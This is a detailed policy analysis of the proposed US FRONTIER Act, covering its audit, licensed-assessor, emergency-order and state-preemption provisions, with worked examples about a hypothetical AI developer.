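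Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their "risk-prevention mechanisms", or to comply with another law. A safety framework consists largely of risk-prevention mechanisms, so that ground alone could justify redacting much of it. The company must explain each redaction, keep the redacted text for at least five years and send Commerce an unredacted copy. Commerce may set standards for the explanations, but the bill creates no procedure for disputing a redaction in a framework or a compliance audit.

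The rules also conflict over audit reports. One provision gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy on request, but the general rule entitles the Under Secretary to the full text of anything the company has redacted. Under either rule, the Attorney General, who would have to sue over violations, gets only the redacted version.

### Deadlines, penalties and lawsuits

Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to issue the minimum requirements for frameworks, define which changes to a model or framework count as significant, and open the reporting channels. Large developers would have a year to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. A company that reaches the large tier later gets 90 days from that point, if that is later than the one-year deadline. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the duties would begin as follows:

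| Duty | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | All frontier developers | First release after enactment |
| 24-hour reports to law enforcement | All frontier developers | On enactment |
| 72-hour reports to Commerce | All frontier developers | When Commerce opens the channel, by 30 June 2027 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large and very large developers | After Commerce opens the channel, by 30 June 2027 |
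| Framework, auditor and registration | Large and very large developers | 1 January 2028 |

Commerce may struggle to meet its own deadlines. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office only in one line of its definitions. The June draft had given similar work to an existing body, CAISI, with $100 million a year and special authority to hire technical experts. The FRONTIER Act authorizes no money, and registration fees could cover only the cost of registration. If the regulations were late, large developers would still have to publish their frameworks on time, without knowing the minimum requirements.

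A developer that breaks any of these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Unlike the state laws, the bill applies its penalties to frontier developers of every size. Marlow's revenue averages $300 million a year, which is less than the $365 million maximum for a single year-long breach. A developer that fails to register faces a separate penalty of $10,000 a day.

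The US Attorney General could sue for the penalty and ask a court to order compliance. So could any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the incident reports. The state would normally have to notify the federal government before suing, and the US Attorney General could join the case. While a federal lawsuit is pending, a state could not start a case over the same violations, and a court would have to pause any case the state had already begun. The bill gives private citizens no right to sue over these duties.

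### Mistakes in the introduced text

Some of the bill's cross-references would need fixing before it could become law. Its definitions are numbered from 1 to 22, but other provisions refer to them as subsections (k), (l), (o), (p), (t) and (v), none of which exist. Each letter's place in the alphabet matches a definition's number, so (l), the twelfth letter, means definition 12, "frontier model." An earlier version probably used letters, and nobody updated the references. The intended meaning is clear enough, but one of the broken references is in the definition of a frontier developer, which every duty depends on.

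The bill defines "substantial modification" as a change in how a company offers a model, such as a new feature. But its definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for substantial modifications, as if the term meant further training.

The bill also contains smaller drafting errors. It requires transparency "summaries" in machine-readable form, but the relevant provision calls for reports, not summaries. The rule that stops states from suing during a federal case cites the paragraph on state lawsuits instead of the one on federal lawsuits. A list of conditions for licensing assessors ends with the word "and". The sponsors could correct all of these by amendment in committee.

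### The case for tiers and the industry's reply

The sponsors argue that a company's duties should grow with its resources. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill targets the handful of companies building the most powerful models and spares start-ups "unnecessary federal red tape". Trahan added that the bill would give developers one national standard to build on.

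The argument works well for companies that never train a frontier model, which would have no obligations. It is weaker within the three tiers, because revenue doesn't measure what a model can do or how well its developer controls it, and the model's danger depends on both. A laboratory with few customers could build a model as dangerous as a market leader's and face much lighter oversight. Revenue indicates how widely people use a company's models and helps the company pay for audits, but a developer that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an auditor whatever its sales.

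The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far but asked the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions. Rep. Lori Trahan's office included the institute's statement in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable statements about the bill.

The technology industry's response was more guarded. In June the Washington Examiner reported objections to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. The July bill limits licensed assessors to the top tier but keeps a yearly audit for large developers. TechNet, an association of technology executives, called the June draft a constructive starting point and welcomed the bill as a continuation of the debate, but did not endorse it.

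OpenAI went further in September by calling for binding rules, though not necessarily these. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026) wrote that the company wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety regulation that was "capability-based". Such rules would apply to a model because of what it can do, whereas the FRONTIER Act's thresholds are based on how much computing power went into the model and how much its developer has earned and spent.

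## The FRONTIER Act's licensed outside assessors

The FRONTIER Act's most demanding duty would apply only to very large frontier developers, probably about five companies. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the company's protection against catastrophic risk is good enough. None of the three state laws requires that judgment.

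### How an assessment differs from an audit

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. If the framework requires the company to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor checks that the company ran the tests. The IVO assesses whether those tests are good enough and whether the company does enough about the results, so a company that followed a weak framework would pass the audit but should fail the IVO's assessment. The IVO also examines how the company governs itself, monitors risks and reduces the ones it finds.

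DLA Piper explained that under the June draft, IVOs would have done both jobs. The July text keeps part of that plan, since a developer must still tell Commerce what its IVO determined about the developer's compliance with its own framework. But the list of what an IVO must report includes no such finding. The bill also doesn't say whether one firm could do both jobs.

### Getting and losing a license

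The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licenses, under regulations due 180 days after enactment. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and how it will recommend fixes and check that companies make them. The plan would also have to name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of everyone doing the work.

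Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives also requires the Under Secretary to find that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses meet the bill's safety standard. On a strict reading, no applicant could meet this requirement, because an assessor can recommend fixes but can't make a company adopt them.

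The Under Secretary must revoke a license on finding that:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- it has lost its independence from the industry;
- models it verified do not meet the standard;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has broken its other duties under the bill.

An IVO can keep its license even if a developer's model is substandard, provided the IVO reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give assessors a reason to report problems, because an IVO that overlooked one could lose its business.

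That reason matters because the companies under assessment would choose their own IVOs. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, warned that auditors whose clients pay them tend to compete to cause the least trouble. He was describing the Illinois law and thought federal licensing rules like those in the June draft could prevent the problem. King considers competition a strength because developers will avoid an assessor with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers could avoid a strict assessor for the same reasons.

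The market has about five customers, so an IVO that lost one would lose about a fifth of its possible clients. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. The FRONTIER Act's bans on conflicts of interest cover compliance auditors but not IVOs, whose conflicts it leaves to Commerce's regulations.

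Commerce might also hesitate to revoke a license, its main sanction, if only two or three IVOs existed, because doing so could leave some companies with nobody to hire.

### What an assessor can examine

An IVO could demand unredacted documents, access to staff and systems, and anything else it reasonably needs. The company could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the company materially restricted the IVO's access, the IVO would have to describe the restriction in its report.

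The assessment also covers models that a company uses only internally. An IVO could therefore examine an unreleased prototype like the one in OpenAI's July incident, along with the sandbox meant to contain it.

### One assessment by the calendar

Suppose Marlow, the hypothetical developer with $12 billion of AI spending, has raised its revenue over 36 months to $6 billion and so entered the top tier. Its IVO finishes a report on 1 March 2029.

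| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO sends the report to Marlow and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| By 15 March | Marlow tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommended fixes |
| By 22 March | The IVO gives Marlow a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| By 31 March | Marlow sends the Under Secretary its framework, the key findings and the opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |
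| By 1 September | The IVO submits its next report |

Suppose the IVO finds in its report that a single employee could copy Marlow's model weights, and recommends requiring two people to approve any transfer. Marlow replies that it will make the change next year, and the IVO's opinion is that this is too late. Marlow must pass that opinion on to Commerce, but section 5 of the bill, which governs IVOs, doesn't require Marlow to act sooner. The section's penalties, up to $1 million a day, apply if a company fails to hire an IVO, denies it access, misses a filing or misrepresents its response, but not if the company rejects the IVO's advice.

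Bullock found the same weakness in the June draft and wanted Congress to fix it in the statute. The July bill requires Commerce to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might help. But that phrase could refer to corrective action by the IVOs, and the penalty provisions don't refer to those rules.

The public would learn less than Commerce would. Marlow would have to publish the IVO's report, but not its own reply or the IVO's opinion of that reply. Readers would see the recommended fix unless Marlow redacted it, but they would not find out that Marlow had put it off. The bill also exempts assessment materials held by the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests. However, federal and state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, and the US Attorney General could see the full report on request.

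### Between regular reports

The bill allows at most six months between reports. The IVO would decide whether a company's risks require more frequent reports, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check earlier findings or after a critical safety incident.

An IVO would also have to send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, that its recommended fixes have become inadequate, or that the company's account of its response is wrong. The company would then have seven days to answer, and the IVO would have seven more to give its opinion. The company would have to send both to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report.

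If an IVO determines that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order but would not have to. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, so an IVO could investigate a warning sign for three weeks before reaching a conclusion and still meet the deadline.

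### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

IVOs would judge companies against what the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A company would meet this standard if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Applied literally, the test could be permissive. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. American regulators often value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the expected loss is $1.3 billion a year. If the model's benefits are worth $20 billion a year, it passes easily. It would still pass if the chance were 1 in 10 and the expected loss $13 billion a year, although few people would accept that risk. An assessor could give a mass-casualty attack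 more weight than the same number of separate deaths, but the bill doesn't direct it to.

The test would also allow the most risk from the most useful models. A model whose benefits exceed its risk would pass even if a cheap safeguard could reduce the risk further. In negligence cases, by contrast, courts often consider whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, over what period, or whether to count benefits that people could get just as well from a competitor's safer model. Two competent IVOs could answer these questions differently, and a developer could hire the one whose answers it preferred.

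The probabilities would be just as hard to settle. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who helped develop the IVO idea, supported the June draft in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She conceded that testers still can't say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe.

Brundage and colleagues mention another approach, where governments set a level of risk that companies must stay below. Under a fixed limit, a company couldn't use a model's profits to justify a greater chance of mass death, although somebody would still have to estimate that chance.

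Commerce could make the FRONTIER Act's test stricter in practice through its minimum requirements for assessments and its approval of each IVO's methods. Hadfield said that under the June draft, the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, would decide which risks were acceptable together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. The July bill's licensing rules give that work to the Under Secretary. The only others they mention are expert panels, which would advise on granting and revoking licenses.

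### Who decides whether to release a model

For the top tier, the bill assigns the formal weighing of benefits and risks to the IVO. The company and Commerce receive the IVO's report at the same time, so the company can't tone it down before Commerce sees it. ARI objected that the bill leaves AI companies to do their own cost-benefit analysis when deciding whether to release a high-risk model, but this is only partly right for the top tier.

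But ARI is right about the release itself, because the bill doesn't require an assessment before a release. Marlow could release a new model in April 2029, a month after its IVO's report, and the next regular report would not be due until September. The IVO would have to report sooner only if it determined that the new model undermined its earlier conclusions, or if the Under Secretary ordered an extra assessment. Even if the IVO reported that Marlow's safeguards were inadequate, that would not block a release. Developers below the top tier have no IVO, and the benefit-against-risk test doesn't apply to them.

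Fathom, the nonprofit that has done most to promote IVOs, supports the bill but has asked Congress to let the government press companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

### Immunity from lawsuits

If a catastrophic risk materialized, the victims could almost never sue the IVO that had assessed the model, provided it held a license at the time. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of that term from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies. The IVO must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk very likely to outweigh any benefit.

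Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They also couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal of the case and the court had ruled on any such request. An IVO that followed the bill and Commerce's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

Suppose criminals use Marlow's model to destroy a chemical plant, killing 60 people and causing $2 billion of damage, and the IVO had carelessly skipped half its planned tests. The families couldn't sue the IVO, because carelessness is not willful misconduct. The plant's owner couldn't sue the IVO for the damage even if it had deliberately lied, because the exception doesn't cover property. Both could still sue Marlow, which the clause doesn't protect, and Commerce could revoke the IVO's license.

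The case for immunity is that few organizations would otherwise take the work. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less money than AI developers and could face legal claims far larger than their fees. Auditors might then refuse to assess the most dangerous models, which most need independent assessment.

But the same authors reject blanket immunity and would protect only auditors that had followed established best practices. Under the FRONTIER Act, a careless IVO gets the same protection as a careful one if both are licensed. The authors also warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. The bill avoids that gap on paper, but a developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, or might cite its IVO's approval as evidence that it had been careful.

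The clause also doesn't cover one of the lawsuits that Brundage and colleagues worry about, in which a company sues an auditor over an honest report that hurt its share price. The immunity applies only to losses from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, so it wouldn't help an IVO whose client sued over bad publicity. Subcontractors may be exposed too. They take on the IVO's duties for their part of the work but don't need a license, and the immunity is for licensed IVOs.

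### Fathom and the idea of competing regulators

Hadfield says she and her colleagues at Fathom developed the model a decade ago. King cites a version from April 2023, in which Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Governments would set goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways of meeting those goals. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations.

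Fathom first promoted voluntary versions of outside assessment in the states. California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, would have given some legal immunity to AI companies that proved they met safety standards, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The FRONTIER Act requires verification for the largest companies and gives the immunity to the assessors instead.

Fathom mainly argues that AI changes too quickly for Congress to write detailed technical rules. With one public standard and several licensed verifiers, methods can improve without a new law, and the government can remove verifiers who do poor work. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, describes the verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes". But the immunity clause would make them accountable almost entirely to Commerce rather than to victims.

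Hadfield adds that guaranteed demand would bring money and talent into the science of measuring AI risk. She compares an IVO's work to an independent crash test, but the bill gives an IVO access to a company's systems without expressly requiring it to test any model itself. Whether an IVO runs its own tests would depend on Commerce's rules and the plan it submits.

### Are there enough assessors?

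The available evidence suggests that nobody was ready to do this work at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of leading AI companies as of that December and concluded that rigorous auditing of the kind they recommend did not yet exist. Most evaluators could only use a model as an ordinary customer would. They seldom examined a company's safeguards or management, and they relied on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Several of the authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and stand to gain from more demand for audits, but they are also criticizing their own field.

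Some early work went deeper. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The paper counts this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of its four levels of assurance. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies and considers the top two infeasible for now. Hadfield names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among the few small groups doing the strongest independent work.

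Five companies with two reports each a year would need only ten assessments, so a handful of IVOs could be enough. But each IVO would need experts in biology, cybersecurity, AI training and corporate governance, which is why the bill lets them subcontract specialized work. Independence would make hiring harder, since many of the people who understand these models best have worked for the companies that make them. King expects former engineers from those companies to set up IVOs. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor, and suggest training academic researchers to enlarge the pool.

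The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

### The earliest date for a first assessment

ARI expects the market to take years to set up, which is consistent with the bill's deadlines. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce's licensing rules would be due by 30 June 2027. A company already in the top tier would have to hire an IVO within a year after Commerce first licensed one with room for a client. If Commerce issued that license on 30 June 2027, the company would have until 30 June 2028 to hire, and the first regular report would be due by about the end of 2028.

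That estimate doesn't include time for Commerce to review applications, and the bill provides no money for the office that would review them. Six months of review would move the first report to mid-2029. The deadline would start running for every company in the tier once Commerce licensed one IVO, even if that IVO could take only one client. If Commerce never licensed an IVO, the duty would never begin.

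The Under Secretary might be able to act sooner by ordering an extra assessment. The bill allows such an order "at any time" to monitor a significant change in risk, and doesn't explicitly require the company to have an IVO already. On that reading, the first compulsory assessment could begin in the second half of 2027, if a licensed IVO were available.

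## The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power applies to frontier developers of every size, including those in the bottom tier, which don't need a safety framework or audit. The sponsors' press release, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists the bill's audits, incident reports and assessments, but not the emergency power.

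### What the Secretary could restrict

An order could apply to a model's development, its deployment or the company's internal use of it, so the Secretary could stop a prototype that no customer has used. Stopping a training run may be harder. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough run, but the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that the Secretary has no power over a run that hasn't yet passed that threshold.

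The Secretary could also limit an order to particular people, uses or means of access, or make it apply only while certain safeguards are missing. If Marlow, the hypothetical developer, had a model that was dangerously good at hacking, the Secretary could cut off public access but let vetted security firms keep using it, or suspend the model until Marlow installed a better filter.

### A definition borrowed from disclosure laws

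The House text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and catastrophic risk means the same as in the rest of the bill. The sponsors took the definition of catastrophic risk almost unchanged from the state laws, which use it to decide what companies must disclose. As a test for shutting a model down, it is arguably too narrow in one respect and too loose in another.

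The emergency power in section 8 is too narrow because it covers only certain kinds of incident. Leaving out a kind of accident would create a gap in a report under a disclosure law, but here it leaves the Secretary with no power to act. Suppose Marlow's model controls the chemicals at several water treatment plants, and an error poisons 200 people. Because the model didn't help with a weapon, attack anyone, commit a crime or escape control, the Secretary couldn't issue an emergency order even if the same error was certain to happen again the next day.

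The definition is too loose about probability. A "foreseeable and material" risk is a sensible test for disclosure, since companies should disclose dangers that may never occur. The word "imminent" should make the test stricter, but the bill's definition requires only the risk to be present or impending, not the harm. A model that might help someone build a biological weapon in two years already carries that risk. Read literally, the definition could let the Secretary suspend any model whose developer had reported a material catastrophic risk. The sponsors probably meant something closer to an emergency, since the Secretary must lift an order once "the risk has passed", according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A court might interpret the definition that way, but the bill could make this explicit.

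Section 8 also doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the risk against the model's benefits, as a licensed assessor (IVO) must, or to choose the mildest restriction that would work.

### The finding and the order

Parshall points out in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* that only IVOs must refer matters to the Secretary, and only about five companies need an IVO. All other developers send their incident reports to the Under Secretary for AI Security, who has no duty to pass them on. The Secretary has no duty to act on any of them.

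To restrict a model for longer than a short initial period, the Secretary must make a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish methods, and without them the finding doesn't have to include an assessment.

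The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can reject the advice. Both work in the Commerce Department, so no other agency has to be involved. S&P Global reported that no other agency reviewed the June directive against Anthropic either.

Every emergency order must:

- name the developer and the models;
- describe the acts or circumstances that create the risk;
- give the basis for the order;
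- set out the restrictions and a timetable for complying;
- state the conditions for lifting it;
- describe any corrective action that would remove the risk.

The Secretary can issue an order even if no corrective action exists.

The four House members who wrote to Commerce in June had sought most of this information. They asked about its technical evaluations, review process and criteria, as well as its legal authority, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Two of the four, Obernolte and Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act with colleagues five weeks later.

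### Who must obey, and for which models

An order takes effect as soon as Commerce serves it on the developer. It binds the developer, its affiliates and any company that takes over their business. It also binds anyone else who knows about the order and works with them on the restricted activity. For example, if an order suspended one of Marlow's models, a cloud company that knew about the order would violate it by continuing to host the model for Marlow.

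Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers every modified version of the model. The bill's examples of modification include fine-tuning, merging the model with another, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Without this rule, Marlow could adjust a suspended model slightly and release it under a new name.

The order also covers any model developed afterward that is trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal workings. Developers often use one model's answers to train the next, so an order against one model could delay its successor. The bill doesn't specify how much training counts as a substantial part. A derived model that Marlow finished before the order would be exempt unless the Secretary named it.

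These rules extend the order to more models but not to more people. If Marlow had already published the weights, the order wouldn't bind a stranger running a copy on his own computers, because he wouldn't be working with Marlow. It also wouldn't bind a competitor that had independently trained a model on the suspended model's answers.

### How long a developer could wait for a court

The Secretary must begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary must notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum time for this, and the Secretary can skip the step by explaining in writing that the danger is too urgent. In that case, the Secretary must promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem after issuing the order.

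Suppose Marlow contests an order, and both sides use nearly all the time the bill allows.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves the provisional order, and Marlow must start to comply |
| 10 | Marlow applies for a hearing, on the last day it can |
| 40 | The Secretary's deadline for holding the hearing and deciding |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional order would lapse, and Marlow sues |
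| 54 | The court's deadline for setting a schedule |
| 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

Marlow would wait 44 days before a court could consider whether the order was lawful. Under the bill, the court must act as fast as possible but has no deadline to rule. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Marlow could shorten the wait by applying sooner, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If Marlow applied on day 1 and the Secretary decided on day 31, the order would lapse on day 38. If the Secretary had not decided by day 45, the order would lapse and no final order could replace it.

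A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary can run the hearing. Marlow would see all the information the Secretary relied on, with no stated exception for classified material. The Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence", which the bill doesn't define, supports the order. Parshall thinks these protections look real, and they are far more than Anthropic got in June, when, as Bullock complained, there was "no due process for the affected company". But the Secretary would still be judging the Secretary's own order.

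No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, so a developer has no ordinary route to court if the Secretary lifts the provisional order or lets it lapse. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the June directive did, could take a company's best model off the market and end without any judge reviewing the evidence. The Secretary couldn't then issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts were materially different, which limits how often this could happen.

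As an exception, a developer can ask a federal court at any time to rule that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. This would cover an argument that Congress can't keep courts out for six weeks. It is less clear that it would cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid section 8 to punish a company for its political views, because that claim is about one order, not the law itself.

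Rozenshtein noted that some saw the June directive as part of a vindictive campaign against Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a government power to block models, he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Under section 8, a company that believed it had suffered either might have to wait for a final order to prove it.

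### What the court could do

Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could hear an ordinary challenge. It could suspend, limit or overturn a final order that was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, the usual one for federal agency decisions, judges ask whether the official considered the relevant facts and gave a reasoned explanation, and they tend to defer on technical questions. Marlow would have a good case if the Secretary had ignored test results showing that a new filter worked, but a weaker one if experts had disagreed about it and the Secretary had sided with the more cautious group. The losing side would have 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

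### Renewing and lifting an order

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer gets no new hearing, though it can challenge each renewal in court.

The Secretary must lift an order, wholly or partly, once the developer has met the conditions stated in it or once lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply for this at any time and is entitled to an answer within 14 days. For a company willing to make the changes Commerce wants, applying would often be the quickest way to get an order lifted. If Marlow installed the required filter on day 5 and applied that day, it would have an answer by day 19, three weeks before the latest date for a hearing decision.

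Four congressional committees would receive a copy of each order and the reasons for it within three days, and a notice within seven days of the order's end. They would also get a report every six months on how the Secretary had used the power.

The public would learn less than the developer, because the Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions, but need not publish provisional orders. Customers would notice if a popular model disappeared, but an order stopping a company's internal use of a prototype could remain secret for weeks. In June, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* urged Commerce to explain publicly what threat it saw, what would remove that threat and whether other companies' models had the same weakness. Under Section 8, the developer would get the first two answers immediately,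 but the public might have to wait for a final order.

### Penalties

Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The $10 million maximum is ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's reporting rules. Marlow, with $6 billion of revenue over three years, takes in about $5.5 million a day, so it would lose money by ignoring an order. A company with $40 billion of annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day and might be able to afford the fine.

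Such a company's executives would have more to fear from the criminal penalty. A person who willfully violates an order, or willfully directs or persuades someone else to do so, could go to prison for up to 10 years and be fined up to $1 million per violation. Parshall calls this a first for a bill on frontier AI.

The US Attorney General could also ask the court to enforce an order. If a person had violated the order or was about to, the court would have to enforce it, without requiring the usual proof that waiting would cause irreparable harm. A developer couldn't defend itself in the enforcement case by arguing that a final order is invalid. It would have to obey the order and challenge it in a separate lawsuit.

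Section 8 has no inspection procedure to confirm that a company has obeyed an order. It also doesn't require developers to build in advance the means to shut a model down quickly.

### Closing the other routes

The exclusivity clause would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it.

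Parshall reads the clause as an attempt by Congress to take back some control from the executive branch, and perhaps to keep the Defense Department from seizing control of a model. He worries that the bill doesn't say how Commerce should work with other agencies that would respond to a dangerous model, such as CISA, which would handle defense, and the FBI, which would investigate.

The clause looks like a direct response to the June directive. Commerce's letter applied "until further notice" and gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under section 8, Commerce would have had to state its reasons, set conditions for lifting the order and offer a hearing, and the provisional order would have expired within 45 days. The main question at the hearing would probably have been whether the jailbreak gave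 users anything they couldn't get from other public models. If Anthropic was right that it didn't, the help would not have counted toward a catastrophic risk, because it was publicly available.

But the clause might not have stopped the directive, because it covers only restrictions based wholly or substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter cited export laws about foreign military intelligence and emerging technology. Commerce could send the same letter again and say its concern was espionage, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. Commerce could also argue that the danger was serious but fell short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The clause would then not apply, and the government could use its older, less regulated powers against this smaller danger, even though it would have to follow section 8 for a catastrophic one.

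The clause also depends on developers being willing to sue. In June, Anthropic chose to cooperate with the government instead of challenging the controls in court, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Informal pressure would be even harder to challenge. OpenAI agreed when the White House asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 models, and declaring a request unenforceable has no effect if it was never enforceable. The same problem could arise with the unpublished federal framework that Conner (2026) examined in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*.

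Supporters value section 8 partly because the Commerce Department would seldom use it. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for leaving technical judgments to outside experts and having the department intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to leaving release decisions with developers but credits the sponsors with including a way to halt deployment.

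## Which state laws the FRONTIER Act would block

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from making AI developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risk, submit to outside audits of it, or report safety incidents. Those duties make up most of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The ban would start the day the bill became law and has no end date.

### What section 9 covers

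The text from the U.S. House of Representatives forbids states and local governments to adopt or enforce any rule that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- telling the state or the public how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, what their tests for those risks found, or facts about a model that bear on them;
- letting outsiders assess how they handle catastrophic risks, or obtaining an approval or registration connected with those risks;
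- reporting safety or security incidents to a government body.

States would keep four powers. They could enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, and set rules for the AI that their own agencies buy and use. They could protect minors from harm by AI systems, for example by requiring age checks. They could also regulate the companies and people who deploy or use AI, as long as those rules put no substantive obligations on developers over how they develop, train, evaluate or release models.

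The exception for general laws may cause disputes. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* found very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means in preemption proposals, beyond that such a law doesn't single out AI. A negligence suit against Marlow, the hypothetical developer, could go ahead however the phrase is interpreted.

| State rule | Under section 9 | Reason |
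|---|---|---|
| Large developers must publish a safety framework (all three states) | Blocked | Disclosure about catastrophic risk |
| Large developers must hire a yearly auditor (Illinois) | Blocked | Outside assessment |
| Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state (all three states) | Blocked | Incident reporting |
| AI companies may not punish whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Allowed | Outside the three areas |
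| Hospitals must tell patients when they use AI | Allowed | Regulates deployers |
| Companies selling AI to state agencies must pass a safety audit | Allowed | State purchasing |
| Large developers must file details of their owners (New York and Illinois) | Doubtful | A kind of registration, but not clearly about catastrophic risk |
| Developers must send the state copies of their federal reports | Doubtful | Perhaps neither "new" nor "substantive" |
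| Developers must be able to shut their models down | Probably allowed | Outside the three areas |

The last row is odd because a state could apparently make Marlow build an off switch, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, even though it couldn't make Marlow publish its test results. Marlow would probably argue that such a law conflicts with the federal system as a whole.

The FRONTIER Act could also block state laws on smaller models. Suppose a state required makers of specialized biology models to publish tests of whether those models could help design a pathogen. The Act would put no duties on these companies if their models fell below 10^26 operations, but Section 9 protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. The state could best defend its law by arguing that the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models only, so the bar doesn't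 cover disclosures about smaller models. That argument wouldn't protect a state law requiring incident reports, because the bar on those isn't limited to catastrophic risk.

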